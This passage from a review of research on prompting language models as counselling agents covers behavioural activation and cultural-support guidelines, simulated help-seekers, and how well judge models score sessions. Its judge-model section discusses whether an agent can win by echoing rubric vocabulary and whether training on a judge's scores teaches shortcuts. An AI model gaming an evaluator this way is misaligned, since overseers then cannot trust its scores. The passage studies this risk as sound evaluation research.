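Thirteen of the 14 components averaged above 3. The chatbot did best where the procedure gave exact instructions. It was weakest at judging whether the person's answers made sense for the treatment. In one session, it accepted an evening nap as an activity without checking whether that was a good idea for someone with depression.

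Kuhlmeier and colleagues report that the chatbot completed all seven phases in every session. They checked completion using markers, such as "[phase 3]", that the chatbot itself wrote, which makes the result less impressive. In two sessions, the chatbot answered each question but never steered the conversation back to the plan. One help-seeker asked for general tips about motivation, stress and social skills, and the other kept asking, "What if that doesn't help?" Counting phase markers would not have revealed this problem, but the experts gave both sessions low scores on most components.

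The scores are approximate because only one expert rated each session for the main results. When another therapist rated 18 of the sessions, the two sets of average scores differed by a mean of 0.68 points.

The prompt almost certainly supplied the structure, since GPT-4o is unlikely to have produced a seven-phase behavioural activation session by chance. It's much less clear how much the prompt contributed to the quality. Without it, GPT-4o might also ask about mood well, and might explain positive reinforcement better if it had more than 30 words. The experiment would have been more informative if it had also tested GPT-4o with only a short instruction to deliver one session of behavioural activation.

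### Does more detail help?

BOLT found that a single sentence could change how often GPT-4 gave solutions, so a longer guideline is only worth using if it works better than a short one. *Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter* (Liu, Arnaout et al., 2026) compared brief and longer instructions for replying to people from different cultures. (This is a different Liu from the one who led ESConv.) The longer instructions improved emotional support but did not reliably improve cultural awareness.

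The CultureCare dataset contains 462 Reddit posts in which people from Arab, Chinese, German or Jewish backgrounds describe their distress. In one, a 17-year-old from Sudan wants to control his anger. He rules out therapy because of the stigma and wonders whether boxing would help.

The baseline prompt told each model to reply as a Reddit user. The brief cue added that the user came from the same culture as the poster. The longer prompt instead gave seven guidelines, adapted from a questionnaire for assessing counsellors' work across cultures. They told the model, for instance, to respect cultural differences and to see the problem in the poster's cultural context. OpenAI's o3-mini scored the replies from 1 to 5.

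| Model | Emotional support: brief cue → guidelines | Cultural awareness: brief cue → guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 4.58 → 4.76 | 3.51 → 3.69 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.07 → 4.44 | 3.26 → 3.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.99 → 4.41 | 3.61 → 3.49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.02 → 4.25 | 3.86 → 3.85 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 4.31 → 4.64 | 3.63 → 3.53 |

The guidelines beat the brief cue on emotional support in all five models, but on cultural awareness in only two. The cultural awareness result is surprising because three of the seven guidelines closely match the three criteria o3-mini used to score it, which should have given the guidelines an advantage.

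The likely reason is that the brief cue names the culture and the guidelines don't. For the Sudanese teenager, the brief cue identifies the culture as Arab. With the guidelines, the model has to work out which culture to take into account. The experiment therefore compares a short fact with a longer set of principles. To test the effect of detail alone, both prompts would have to name the culture.

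It's also unclear why principles about culture improved emotional support. They may have made the models write less like Reddit users and more like counsellors. A control prompt of the same length would help settle this.

Longer prompts weren't always better. A combined prompt included the person's culture, most of the guidelines and human annotations of the post, which marked passages that expressed distress or referred to that culture. This prompt scored highest for cultural awareness in all five models, but in four of them it scored lower for emotional support than the guidelines alone.

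People from each culture also chose the best prompt for each of the three smaller models, once for emotional support and once for cultural awareness, which makes 24 choices. Prompts with the human annotations won 21 of them. The guidelines won the other three, all for emotional support, and the brief cue won none. The annotations identify what matters in each post, which a general guideline can't do. But a person needs about ten minutes to write them for each post, so a chatbot would need another way to produce them.

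Each model wrote only one reply to each post, so these results don't show whether detail helps a chatbot guide a whole conversation. The seven guidelines are also fairly vague. For example, "Be comfortable with differences" describes an attitude and gives a model little to act on.

The kind of detail may matter more than the amount. Kuhlmeier and colleagues propose replacing the instruction to explain positive reinforcement with three steps: offer an analogy, contrast natural rewards with ones the person chooses, and check that the person has understood. They also suggest a template for tracking mood and a rule for returning to the plan after an unrelated question. These changes address faults the experts found, but the team has not yet tested them.

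### Do guidelines still help newer models?

The counsellors' and supporters' replies in the studies above all came from models released in 2024 or earlier, even though three of those studies appeared in 2026. Comparisons of newer models with and without a counselling guideline are hard to find. GPT-5.6 changes its first reply when a prompt calls it a therapist, but that prompt contained no counselling method.

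The closest test of newer models, *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging about prompts. It studied Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra, and defined ten "moves" a therapist can make, including asking for information, reflecting, challenging a belief and teaching a skill. The models read real therapy sessions up to a certain point and wrote the therapist's next message. A classifier labelled the moves in each message about as reliably as the psychologists who labelled a sample by hand.

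Adding the list of moves to the system prompt had little effect on how closely the models resembled human therapists. Baldo and colleagues then offered the same moves as tools, which are functions that a model can call, and required the model to call one before writing its reply. This roughly halved the average difference between the models and the therapists in how often they used each move. The models also chose the same move as the therapist 7 to 9 percentage points more often.

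The difference may arise because a tool call makes the model choose a move for every reply, whereas the model can reply without using a list in its prompt. Kang and colleagues' experiment also suggests this, since GPT-3.5 did better when a second model chose a specific strategy for each reply.

This doesn't show that guidelines have stopped working. The models already had a prompt, written with clinicians, on how to act as a therapist, so the experiment tested an addition to those instructions. A list of moves also differs from a method like Hill's, which gives some idea of when to use each skill. Baldo and colleagues measured only how much the models resembled therapists, not which replies were better.

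In their study, all three models by default asked far more questions than the human therapists did, while GPT-4 in BOLT asked too few. LLM4CBT's prompt, with its many example questions, corrected this in GPT-4 but could make these newer models worse. Kiuchi and colleagues' prompt might suit them better because it requires two reflections before each question. Developers can't assume that a guideline that helped one model will help its successor, even if the successor follows instructions more closely.

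Two other projects used newer models, but we can't tell from them what a guideline adds. Zhu and colleagues built three counsellors from GPT-5.2 to help people stop smoking. The first was told to be persuasive and confrontational, which motivational interviewing forbids. The second had a motivational interviewing prompt, and the third had the same prompt plus guidance on which strategy to use at each point. There was no counsellor without instructions, so if the second does much better than the first, the good prompt may have helped, or the bad prompt may explain the whole difference.

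*StoryMI* (2026) describes a system that generates both sides of a therapy conversation. In an example with GPT-5-nano, removing the step that assigns motivational interviewing behaviours made the therapist more directive. But even with that step, the therapist asks at the second turn what "one small step" might help the client calm down. A supervisor might well think this too early, because the client has only just described an argument.

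The table brings together the comparisons with usable results, along with the behavioural activation chatbot, which had none.

| Study | Guideline | Model | Compared with | Rater | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiuchi and colleagues | Two reflections before each question | GPT-4-turbo | Same model with a one-line counsellor prompt | 15 counselling experts | Overall quality up 0.80 on a 1–5 scale |
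| Kim and colleagues | CBT questioning | GPT-4 | Same model, uninstructed | GPT-4, labelling behaviours | Match with therapists' categories up from 16.2% to 43.4% |
| *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing* | Customised motivational interviewing prompt | GPT-4 | Same model with its original prompt | Trained classifier | High-quality responses up from 38.5% to 46.8% |
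| Kuhlmeier and colleagues | Seven-phase behavioural activation | GPT-4o | Nothing | 10 clinical experts | Unknown; average score 4.03 out of 6 |
| Liu, Arnaout and colleagues | Seven cultural guidelines | Five open models | Same models with a brief cultural cue | o3-mini | Emotional support up 0.18 to 0.42; cultural awareness from 0.12 lower to 0.18 higher |
| Baldo and colleagues | List of ten moves in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2, GPT 5.6 Terra | Same models with only a clinician prompt | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, labelling moves | Little change in resemblance to therapists |

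## Are simulated help-seekers a fair test?

Simulated help-seekers make a comparison fair in one respect, because every agent gets the same person to help. But most are unusually easy to help. They explain their problem clearly, accept what the agent says and cheer up within a few messages. Agents score much worse when the simulated person is guarded or argumentative, so a guideline that works with easy help-seekers may not work with harder ones.

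### Why do researchers simulate people?

Researchers simulate help-seekers mainly for ethical reasons. To find out whether a guideline helps, they need some people to talk to the version they expect to be worse, and some of those people may be in serious trouble. *PAIR-SAFE* (Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites the risk to real patients as a reason for building its simulator.

Simulation also makes it easier to run many conversations. In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) paid eight experienced counsellors to play difficult help-seekers in a laboratory. Each counsellor talked with three agents, giving 24 conversations. The team then simulated 50 help-seekers, each in an ordinary and a difficult version, and ran every version with 17 agents, for a total of 1,700 conversations.

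### An open person and a guarded one

A role card might describe a nurse who gave a patient the wrong dose three weeks ago. The patient was fine, but the nurse now dreads every shift and hasn't told her husband.

An open version of the nurse begins, "I made a drug error three weeks ago. Nobody was hurt, but I'm so ashamed I can't sleep, and I haven't told my husband." The uninstructed agent offers four tips, including talking to her husband. She replies, "Thank you, that really helps. I'll tell him tonight." The instructed agent instead asks what the shame is like, and she replies, "I think I've always believed I'm only worth something if I never make mistakes."

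A judge model may credit the instructed agent with helping the simulated help-seeker reach an insight, although she produced it in answer to one simple question. The guideline would then look more effective than it would with someone who needs longer to reach an insight. Her openness could also hide the guideline's effect. She told the uninstructed agent about the error, the shame and the husband without being asked, so its tips fit her situation quite well. If she thanks both agents warmly, the judge might reasonably rate them equally.

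A guarded version of the nurse begins, "Bit sick of work." The uninstructed agent gives her tips about burnout, and she answers, "Tried all that." The instructed agent asks what has been getting to her, and she answers, "Dunno. Nights, mostly."

If the instructed agent next remarks that nights seem to have become harder and doesn't press her, she may mention the error a little later. The guideline would then make a bigger difference than it did with the open nurse, because the agent that gave tips never found out what was wrong. But if the instructed agent keeps asking open questions, she may close the chat, and the guideline will have made things worse.

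A simulated help-seeker who opens up easily can bias the comparison in either direction, even when both agents are given the same role card, because that openness may help one agent more than the other.

### How do simulated people differ from real ones?

*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated patients with depression to human ones. It tested seven models in each of two frameworks for simulating patients, PATIENT-Ψ and Roleplay-doh, with another model as the therapist. The human patients wrote an average of 18 words per message, while the simulated ones wrote between 64 and 319, depending on the model and framework.

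The simulated patients also recovered too quickly. A model labelled each message as showing a patient who was stuck in the problem, beginning to reflect on it, or changing. Throughout the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the human patients' messages were labelled stuck, whereas the simulated patients began moving on by about the third turn and their tone became more positive by the fourth. The simulated patients also wrote almost no neutral messages after the first turn, while 30% to 50% of the human patients' messages were neutral at any point.

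In ESC-Judge, each speaker gets at most ten messages. If the help-seeker starts to recover by the third or fourth message, almost any agent will seem to help.

The human patients in PSI-Bench were not real patients either. Privacy rules make therapy recordings hard to obtain, so Hoang and colleagues used acted and crowdsourced conversations. Real patients might take even longer to change than actors, who have no depression to recover from. The team checked its ranking of the 14 simulators with 20 mental health professionals, who agreed with it in 92% of comparisons. But these comparisons only involved simulators at least four places apart, so the ranking can separate good simulators from poor ones but can't show which of two good simulators is better.

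More capable models do not always simulate patients more convincingly. In both frameworks, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b resembled the human patients more closely than the larger gpt-oss-120b did. Hoang and colleagues suspect that stronger models are too coherent and self-aware. The professionals similarly found the less realistic conversations too polished, with solutions proposed too quickly.

Traits on the role card may also fail to appear in the conversation. In *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, Heo, Jin and Jo (2026) gave models profiles that specified, for example, low, medium or high resistance to the supporter. A labeller then tried to identify the level from the dialogue. GPT-5 scored 0.25 on macro-F1 for resistance, which is no better than guessing among three levels. It seems to have shown the same level of engagement in every conversation, whatever the profile said. It was much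 better at swearing when the profile called for it, scoring 0.84.

ESC-Judge's sample role card describes someone who distrusts therapists. If GPT-4o plays that role the way GPT-5 played these roles, it may never express that distrust to the agent.

Kim and colleagues checked their simulator differently, starting from the 259 motivational interviewing sessions that BOLT also used. GPT-5-nano extracted each client's emotions, beliefs, symptoms and recurring stories, and the simulator used these to continue the client's side of the session. The simulated continuations were 59% closer in meaning to what the same client really said than to what a different client said, but only 0.71% closer in style.

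The simulator therefore stays on the right subject but sounds only slightly more like its own client than like other clients. The style measure counts words such as "the" and "but", which most people use at similar rates, so a large gap was unlikely. The 59% is less impressive because GPT-5-nano had read the whole session, including the part the simulator was supposed to continue, and because clients with different problems would differ in meaning anyway. Neither measure shows whether the simulated clients resist as much as the real ones or take as long to open up.

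### Making the person more realistic

Heo and colleagues trained their simulator on 11,066 conversations from Reddit support groups and deliberately kept the short, rude and untidy messages. Developers can set nine features of the help-seeker:

- **Psychological:** way of coping, style of speaking, resistance, engagement, self-disclosure, and the balance of positive, neutral and negative reactions to the supporter.
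- **Linguistic:** message length, swearing and number of turns.

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the conversations, but the profile tended to lose its influence as the dialogue grew longer. This is instruction drift again, but in the help-seeker instead of the agent. They therefore added four small sets of weights to the model. The profile determines how strongly each set influences the replies, and this mixture stays fixed throughout the conversation.

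Scores rose to 0.43 for resistance and 0.45 for self-disclosure, compared with 0.25 for GPT-5 on both. Despite this improvement, the simulated person still often fails to match the profile. Three graduate students in clinical psychology compared the new simulator with ESC-Judge's in 90 pairs of conversations. They found the new one more convincing as a help-seeker in 72% of cases and more psychologically plausible in 62%.

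Reddit users are not typical of everyone who seeks help. Heo and colleagues found that they expressed themselves more plainly and briefly than clients in spoken counselling, but disclosed more. A developer would need different profiles for a public chatbot and one used in a clinic.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,500 published counselling cases in Chinese for *CARE-Bench* and turned 500 of them into client profiles. Ten psychologists talked with the simulated clients and wrote an average of five principles per client to correct whatever seemed unrealistic. For each client message, a model turns the principles into yes-or-no questions and revises the message until it passes.

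Two psychology professionals rated 50 of these clients on a seven-point scale, with and without the principles. With the principles, the authenticity rating rose from 5.85 to 6.25. The rating for how much the client challenged the counsellor rose from 3.83 to 4.08 but remained the lowest of the six. Even after psychologists had corrected them, the clients were far better at staying in character than at challenging the counsellor.

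One of the principles has a mistrustful client respond to suggestions with "stubborn refutation or questioning" at first but "later reveal inner helplessness". An agent might therefore receive this disclosure just by keeping the conversation going, without having done anything to gain the client's trust.

CARE-Bench adapted its method for simulating clients from Roleplay-doh. In PSI-Bench, Roleplay-doh's simulated patients resembled human patients less than PATIENT-Ψ's did with six of the seven models, and the two were nearly tied with the seventh. But PSI-Bench did not test CARE-Bench's clients, which follow principles more specific to each person.

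### How do agents cope with difficult people?

The counsellors in Yang and colleagues' study identified six kinds of difficult behaviour in help-seekers: signs of serious risk, low engagement, resistance, limited self-disclosure, unstable emotions and rigid negative thinking. They complained that agents often offered a little empathy and then gave advice without exploring the problem. They also found many replies generic and thought some agents agreed with the help-seeker too readily.

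The team built most of these behaviours into a simulator run by DeepSeek-V3.2. A judge model scored each agent from 1 to 5, once with ordinary help-seekers and once with difficult ones. The table shows six of the 17 agents. The last two are specialised Chinese counselling models.

| Agent | Empathy: ordinary → difficult | Helpfulness: ordinary → difficult | Mood improvement: ordinary → difficult |
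|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.00 → 3.12 | 4.82 → 2.02 | 4.88 → 1.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.00 → 2.76 | 4.54 → 1.82 | 4.98 → 1.38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.92 → 2.88 | 4.34 → 1.94 | 4.76 → 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 4.28 → 2.06 | 2.98 → 1.44 | 3.42 → 1.08 |
| SoulChat2.0 | 4.44 → 2.04 | 3.22 → 1.34 | 3.24 → 1.02 |
| PsyChat | 1.96 → 1.62 | 1.56 → 1.22 | 1.10 → 1.06 |

With ordinary help-seekers, several models got a perfect score for empathy, so a guideline could not have raised their scores even if it improved their replies. With difficult help-seekers, empathy scores differed among the better agents, but all 17 agents scored near the bottom of the scale for mood improvement, between 1.00 and 1.54.

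Heo and colleagues tested seven agents: GPT-5-mini, Llama-3-8B and five versions of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on different support datasets. All seven scored lower on each of five support skills with the Reddit-trained simulator than with ESC-Judge's. The table shows the scores for two of these skills, which a judge model again rated from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Comforting: ESC-Judge's simulator → Reddit-trained | Suggestions: ESC-Judge's simulator → Reddit-trained |
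|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 4.98 → 4.48 | 4.07 → 2.82 |
| Llama-Psych8k | 4.69 → 3.80 | 4.03 → 3.57 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.91 → 4.30 | 4.00 → 3.30 |
| Llama-CounselChat | 4.45 → 3.58 | 3.99 → 3.53 |
| Llama-ExTES | 4.87 → 4.11 | 3.80 → 3.21 |
| Llama-ESConv | 4.27 → 3.15 | 3.20 → 2.30 |
| Llama-PsyInsight | 4.32 → 3.02 | 3.05 → 1.98 |

GPT-5-mini dropped from first place to fifth for suggestions, so the choice of simulator can change the agents' ranking as well as their scores. It could also change the ranking of two versions of one agent with different prompts.

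A lower score for suggestions doesn't always mean worse support, because an agent that follows Hill's guideline should hold back advice when a guarded person has revealed very little. But when the researchers read the low-scoring dialogues, they also found real failures, such as agents that kept apologising to people who resisted or kept questioning people who barely replied. An instruction to ask open questions could easily make the repeated questioning worse.

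The judge might simply have marked agents down for having unpleasant conversations. To check this, two graduate students in clinical psychology rated 60 of the dialogues, and they also gave lower scores with the Reddit-trained simulator. For four of the five skills, they found a larger drop than the judge did. (The researchers chose dialogues to cover the full range of score gaps, so the size of these drops doesn't tell us what is typical.)

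CARE-Bench found that agents performed worse with clients who were disagreeable, closed to new ideas, poorly organised or emotionally unstable. In some of the worst conversations, the agent kept suggesting that an anxious client calm down, or pressed tasks on someone who already felt trying was pointless.

Scores on MindEval fell by no more than 5% when patients had severe symptoms, whereas GPT-5.4's empathy score fell by 38% with Yang and colleagues' difficult help-seekers. The two tests differ in many ways, but this suggests that how a person behaves in the conversation can affect a chatbot's score more than how ill they are. If so, adding severe diagnoses to the role cards would not make a test much harder.

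### Can a simulated person be too difficult?

The simulator probably causes some of the drop in Yang and colleagues' test. Before each of the help-seeker's messages, it has a 30% chance of forcing the person's mood to get worse, whatever the agent has just written. It then prompts the model to find a cause in the agent's last reply, such as a misunderstanding or impractical advice. Over ten messages, the chance of at least one forced setback is 97% and the average is three, so even a perfect agent would have trouble improving the person's mood.

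This rule also seems to cause most of the drop in scores. With ordinary help-seekers, SoulChat2.0 scored 4.44 for empathy. Adding only the unstable emotions lowered the score to 2.16, close to the 2.04 it scored with all the difficult behaviours together. Adding only limited self-disclosure lowered it to 4.14. The headline drops therefore reflect the effect of people who turn against the agent more than that of people who are slow to open up.

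Forced setbacks should affect an agent about equally with and without a guideline. But they add noise and sometimes penalise a good reply, which would make a small benefit from the guideline harder to detect.

Scores also depend on which model plays the help-seeker. SoulChat2.0 scored 2.62 for empathy when GPT-4o played the difficult person and 1.68 when Qwen3-8B did. A comparison of prompts should use at least two models as help-seekers, in case the result depends on how one model plays a difficult person.

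The counsellors regarded signs of serious risk as important, but because of the safety controls on language models, Yang and colleagues did not tell the simulator to produce them. In one of the laboratory conversations, a counsellor playing a student mentioned self-harm. The agent replied that the subject might cause discomfort and asked about other ways to relax, a failure that tests with the simulator would not have revealed.

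### Would a guideline's gain survive?

None of these five studies ran the same agent with and without a counselling guideline. The drops that Yang, Heo, Wang and colleagues found concern agents in general, and Hoang and colleagues tested only the simulated patients. Kim and colleagues compared versions of an agent, but every version had the principles of motivational interviewing in its prompt. The versions differed in whether a second model checked each reply before the client saw it.

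ESC-Judge tests a guideline, but with very agreeable simulated help-seekers. Heo and colleagues measured the sentiment of what such help-seekers wrote, on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Those in ESC-Judge averaged 0.92, while the Reddit-trained ones averaged −0.06. Scoring a whole conversation at once tends to push scores towards an extreme, but such a positive score is still odd for people in distress. ESC-Judge's result is therefore evidence that the Hill prompt helps with cooperative people, but we can't assume it helps with guarded ones.

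The gain might grow, because premature advice was among the counsellors' main complaints and the Hill prompt encourages an agent to explore first. But it might also shrink. The agents in Yang and colleagues' simulator test were already prompted to ask open questions and not to rush into advice, yet the best of them scored only 2.04 out of 5 for guided exploration. They might have scored even lower without those instructions, but the study didn't test this.

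One of GPT-5.4's conversations shows how following a guideline could make an agent less helpful. A man caught between his mother and his wife describes their arguments about childcare. GPT-5.4 reflects his feelings and asks which part is hardest. He asks what use that question is, because he wants to know what to do. GPT-5.4 agrees that he has a point and suggests sentences he could say to each of them, which he finds practical. He might have stopped engaging if the agent had insisted on more exploration.

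The closest experiment to the one we need tested training rather than prompting. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a mixture of GPT-5.4's conversations with ordinary and difficult help-seekers, then tested it with both kinds. Helpfulness and empathy improved with both, but less with difficult help-seekers, even though the training had included them. Helpfulness rose by 1.72 points with ordinary help-seekers and 0.50 with difficult ones, while empathy rose by 1.04 and 0.70.

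The same design would work for a guideline prompt. Researchers could write an open and a guarded version of each of 100 role cards, then run the agent on all 200 twice, once with the guideline and once with a placeholder prompt that only asks for a warm counsellor, for a total of 400 conversations. The guideline would still show a gain with guarded people if its average stage score with them were reliably above 0.5. With the standard deviation of 0.35 assumed earlier, the 95% interval for that average would extend about 0.07 on either side. The interval for the difference between the scores with open and guarded people would be wider, at about 0.10 on either side.

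Someone who hasn't seen the role cards should first confirm that the help-seekers meant to be guarded really are. The researchers would also have to decide what makes these help-seekers open up. If the card says "open up when the agent reflects your feelings", the guideline will almost certainly appear effective, because that rule already assumes that Hill's method works. Yang and colleagues' help-seekers become more willing to talk when a reply seems accurate and helpful, so their openness depends on what the model treats as good support. Training a simulator on real conversations avoids the need for a handwritten rule, but Heo and colleagues trained theirs on people's conversations with other Reddit users, not with counsellors.

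Counsellors could then play some of the guarded people, talking to both versions of the agent in random order without knowing which was which. If eight counsellors each played three roles, they would produce 24 pairs of conversations. The version with the guideline would have to win at least 17 pairs for the 95% interval to exclude 50%, even if we treated the pairs as independent. Twenty-four pairs are too few to detect a small gain, but enough to reveal a large difference between the counsellors' results and the simulator's.

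## Can a judge model tell whether the guideline was followed?

Judge models usually agree with people about which of two conversations shows more empathy or has more open questions. They are worse at telling whether an agent held back at the right moment, and when asked for a single overall score, they can rank conversations in the opposite order from people. In a study by Kiuchi and colleagues, 15 experts clearly preferred counselling sessions with a structured guideline to those with a one-line prompt. Four recent models also rated the sessions, and three of them gave higher overall marks to those with the one-line prompt, though for one of them the difference was tiny.

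### ESC-Judge and two PhD students

Madani and Srihari checked their judge model, o1-mini, on 100 randomly chosen pairs of conversations. Two PhD students chose a winner, or a tie, on each of the nine skills. The researchers dropped the ties and calculated the match rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge and the human raters picked the same winner. The table gives the rates for whole stages, with Wilson intervals, after averaging the verdicts as in the main experiment.

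| Stage | Matches | Match rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 24 of 28 | 0.86 | 0.69 to 0.94 |
| Insight | 24 of 29 | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.92 |
| Action | 23 of 27 | 0.85 | 0.68 to 0.94 |

Each rate is based on fewer than 30 cases. For exploration, the judge's true rate of disagreement with the students could be anywhere from under 10% to 30%. The differences between the stages are far too small to be meaningful. Madani and Srihari also report the rates inconsistently. Their abstract swaps the figures for exploration and action, and their list of contributions swaps those for insight and action.

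The abstract also describes the judge as having "human-level reliability". Supporting that claim would require knowing how often the two students agreed with each other on these pairs, which the paper doesn't report.

It's also unclear what counts as a case. Single skills had 71 to 88 cases with a clear winner, but whole stages had only 27 to 29, which would be odd if each case were a pair of conversations. A case may instead be one student's rating of one of the 15 pairings of agents, which would give 30 cases per stage, minus a few ties. If so, the judge's verdict on each pairing counts twice, and the intervals should be wider than those in the table.

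Dropping the ties makes the test easier because it removes the closest comparisons. Close comparisons may be common when the two agents are the same model with different prompts, but only a fifth of the experiment's pairs are same-model pairs. The random sample probably contained about 20 of them, and Madani and Srihari don't report a separate match rate for these.

A crude rule could also do well on this test. If the students preferred the instructed agent in, say, 80% of its pairings with an uninstructed agent, a program that always chose the agent with the Hill prompt's style would match them in 80% of those pairs without judging any skill. Match rates for pairs in which both agents had the guideline would help rule this out.

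The results for single skills show more clearly where the judge has trouble.

| Skill | Match rate | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic understanding | 0.91 | 79 |
| Encouragement of emotional expression | 0.86 | 72 |
| Exploration of thoughts and narratives | 0.86 | 79 |
| Establish a trusting foundation | 0.84 | 73 |
| Ensure readiness and collaboration | 0.77 | 83 |
| Use gentle challenges and interpretations | 0.76 | 88 |
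| Clarify the desired change | 0.75 | 77 |
| Brainstorm and evaluate options | 0.72 | 85 |
| Assess readiness for insight | 0.58 | 71 |

The last rate, for readiness, is 41 matches out of 71, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.69, so the judge may have done no better than a coin toss. Readiness includes noticing that someone is confused or unsure and not pushing them. A reflection of feeling appears in the text, but to credit restraint, the judge has to identify what the agent could have said and didn't. Restraint is also what a model that advises too early most needs to learn. The students may also have disagreed with each other about readiness, in which case no judge could have matched both.

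Before Madani and Srihari averaged the judge's verdicts, the match rates were 0.88 for exploration, 0.73 for insight and 0.74 for action. Averaging raised the rates for insight and action by about ten points, probably because some of the judge's errors cancelled out. A result averaged over 25 role cards therefore deserves more trust than the verdict on any one conversation.

### Can an agent win by using the right words?

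The Hill prompt and the judge's rubric come from the same textbook, so an agent might win by repeating the book's vocabulary. Suppose our apprentice electrician says, "I don't really want to get into my dad." The agent replies, "I hear that, and I want to be sure you're ready to explore this. What do you think his approval means to you?" The agent mentions readiness but then ignores it, and a judge looking for attention to readiness might still give it credit.

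A test of adherence has to use the guideline as its standard, so it isn't a flaw in itself that the agent's prompt and the judge's criteria come from the same source. But it's still unclear whether the judge rewards what the agent does or only how it talks.

The two PhD students can't settle this because they used the same nine definitions as the judge and may have been impressed by the same phrases.

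*TherapyGym* tested whether CBT vocabulary alone affects a judge model's scores. Its judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scores conversations on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to assess CBT therapists. The researchers rewrote two or three of the therapist's messages in each of 320 sessions to add CBT terms without improving the content. In another version, they made the same messages longer and smoother without adding CBT terms.

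| Version | CBT terms per session | Score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.87 | 0.232 |
| With CBT terms added | 6.38 | 0.228 |
| Longer and smoother | – | 0.227 |

More than tripling the number of CBT terms didn't raise the score. This is reassuring, but it may not apply to ESC-Judge, whose judge chooses between two transcripts instead of scoring one at a time against detailed descriptions of each level. Researchers could easily run the same check on ESC-Judge by adding Hill's vocabulary to the uninstructed agent's messages and having the judge compare each altered transcript with the original. If the vocabulary alone doesn't sway the judge, most of the verdicts should be ties.

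Using the judge's scores to train a model is a harder test, because the model tends to learn whatever shortcuts the judge rewards. The TherapyGym team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, this way, and the judge's average score rose from 0.16 to 0.59. Scores from two CBT practitioners, who didn't know which version they were reading, rose almost identically, from 0.15 to 0.57. Both practitioners were co-authors, but a clinician from outside the project also rated ten sessions from each version, giving averages of 0.19 before training and 0.69 after. Most of what the judge rewarded therefore seems to be what clinicians recognise as CBT skill.

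The team also kept the model unchanged and had a program rewrite its prompt using the judge's feedback, which raised the score from 0.23 to 0.49. This test is the most circular, because the prompt was rewritten to raise the same judge's score, and the team reports no clinicians' ratings of this version. The clinicians' verdict on the trained model makes a real improvement plausible, but rewriting the prompt might have raised the score through shortcuts that training did not produce.

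### Four judges and 15 experts

Kiuchi and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each score the 18 expert-rated sessions three times on the same five scales. The results show that a judge model can score consistently and still disagree with the experts. Even a judge whose scores are fairly close to the experts' can fail to detect the difference between two prompts.

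A judge model is consistent if it gives the same session a similar score each time. The researchers measured this with single-run reliability, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between sessions rather than chance differences between runs. It ranged from .33 for Opus 4.8 on softening sustain talk to .96 for Fable 5 on cultivating change talk.

All four models rated overall quality much too high. On a scale from 1 to 5, their scores exceeded the experts' by an average of 1.17 points for Opus 4.8, 1.37 for Fable 5, 1.53 for GPT-5.5 and 1.93 for Gemini.

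A generous judge can still be useful for comparing prompts. If it adds the same amount *b* to every score, the extra cancels out:

(x + b) − (y + b) = x − y

These judges did not overrate both sets of sessions by the same amount. If they had, their scores could still have shown which set was better. The table shows their overall scores for the GPT-4-turbo sessions with each prompt.

| Rater | One-line prompt | Structured prompt | Difference |
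|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 | +0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | +0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | −0.06 |
| Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | −0.47 |

GPT-5.5 overrated the one-line sessions by 2.22 points and the structured ones by only 0.92. A developer who relied on GPT-5.5 or Fable 5 would have concluded that the guideline made the counselling worse. Running Fable 5 again would not have exposed the mistake, because its overall scores were quite consistent, with a reliability of .81. Opus 4.8 was the closest to the experts and just as consistent, but it gave the prompts nearly the same scores. Gemini correctly scored the structured sessions higher, but its scores were so close to 5 that they left little room to show an improvement.

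The judges did much better on specific skills. All four rated the structured sessions higher for partnership, empathy and cultivating change talk, as the experts did. They were less accurate about the size of the improvement. On partnership, the experts' scores rose by 1.11 points, Opus 4.8's by 1.19 and Gemini's by 2.92.

One of the one-line sessions suggests why the overall scores went wrong. A man in his sixties says that his new supervisor's instructions are too strict and that he can't bring himself to speak up. In its third message, the counsellor suggests writing down examples and talking to colleagues, and the client agrees. The counsellor's remaining seven messages are almost entirely praise, good wishes and invitations to come back, and at one point it says good night. The session is polite and orderly and reaches a plan quickly, but the counsellor never explores his fear of speaking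 up.

Kiuchi and colleagues found that the judges' explanations often rewarded respectful wording, clear structure and rapid planning even when there was little emotional depth. More reasoning didn't fix this. Opus 4.8 overrated overall quality by 1.17 points at its highest reasoning setting and by 0.83 points at a lower one.

The experts were not a perfect standard either. A single expert's ratings had a reliability of only .25 for overall quality and .03 for softening sustain talk, where individual experts hardly agreed at all. Averaging the ratings of eight to ten experts gives much more reliable results for everything except softening sustain talk. The judges' higher reliabilities don't show that they are better raters, because they measure how consistently one model repeats its own ratings, while the experts' reliabilities measure how closely different people agree about the same session.

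*StoryMI* also found that judge models were too generous in scoring adherence. They gave uniformly high scores to dialogues from different models, with GPT's averaging 4.59 out of 5, while human experts' scores varied more. Scores that uniform can't be used to tell which prompt worked. Judges and experts differed most on adherence and naturalness.

### Scoring sessions with clinical scales

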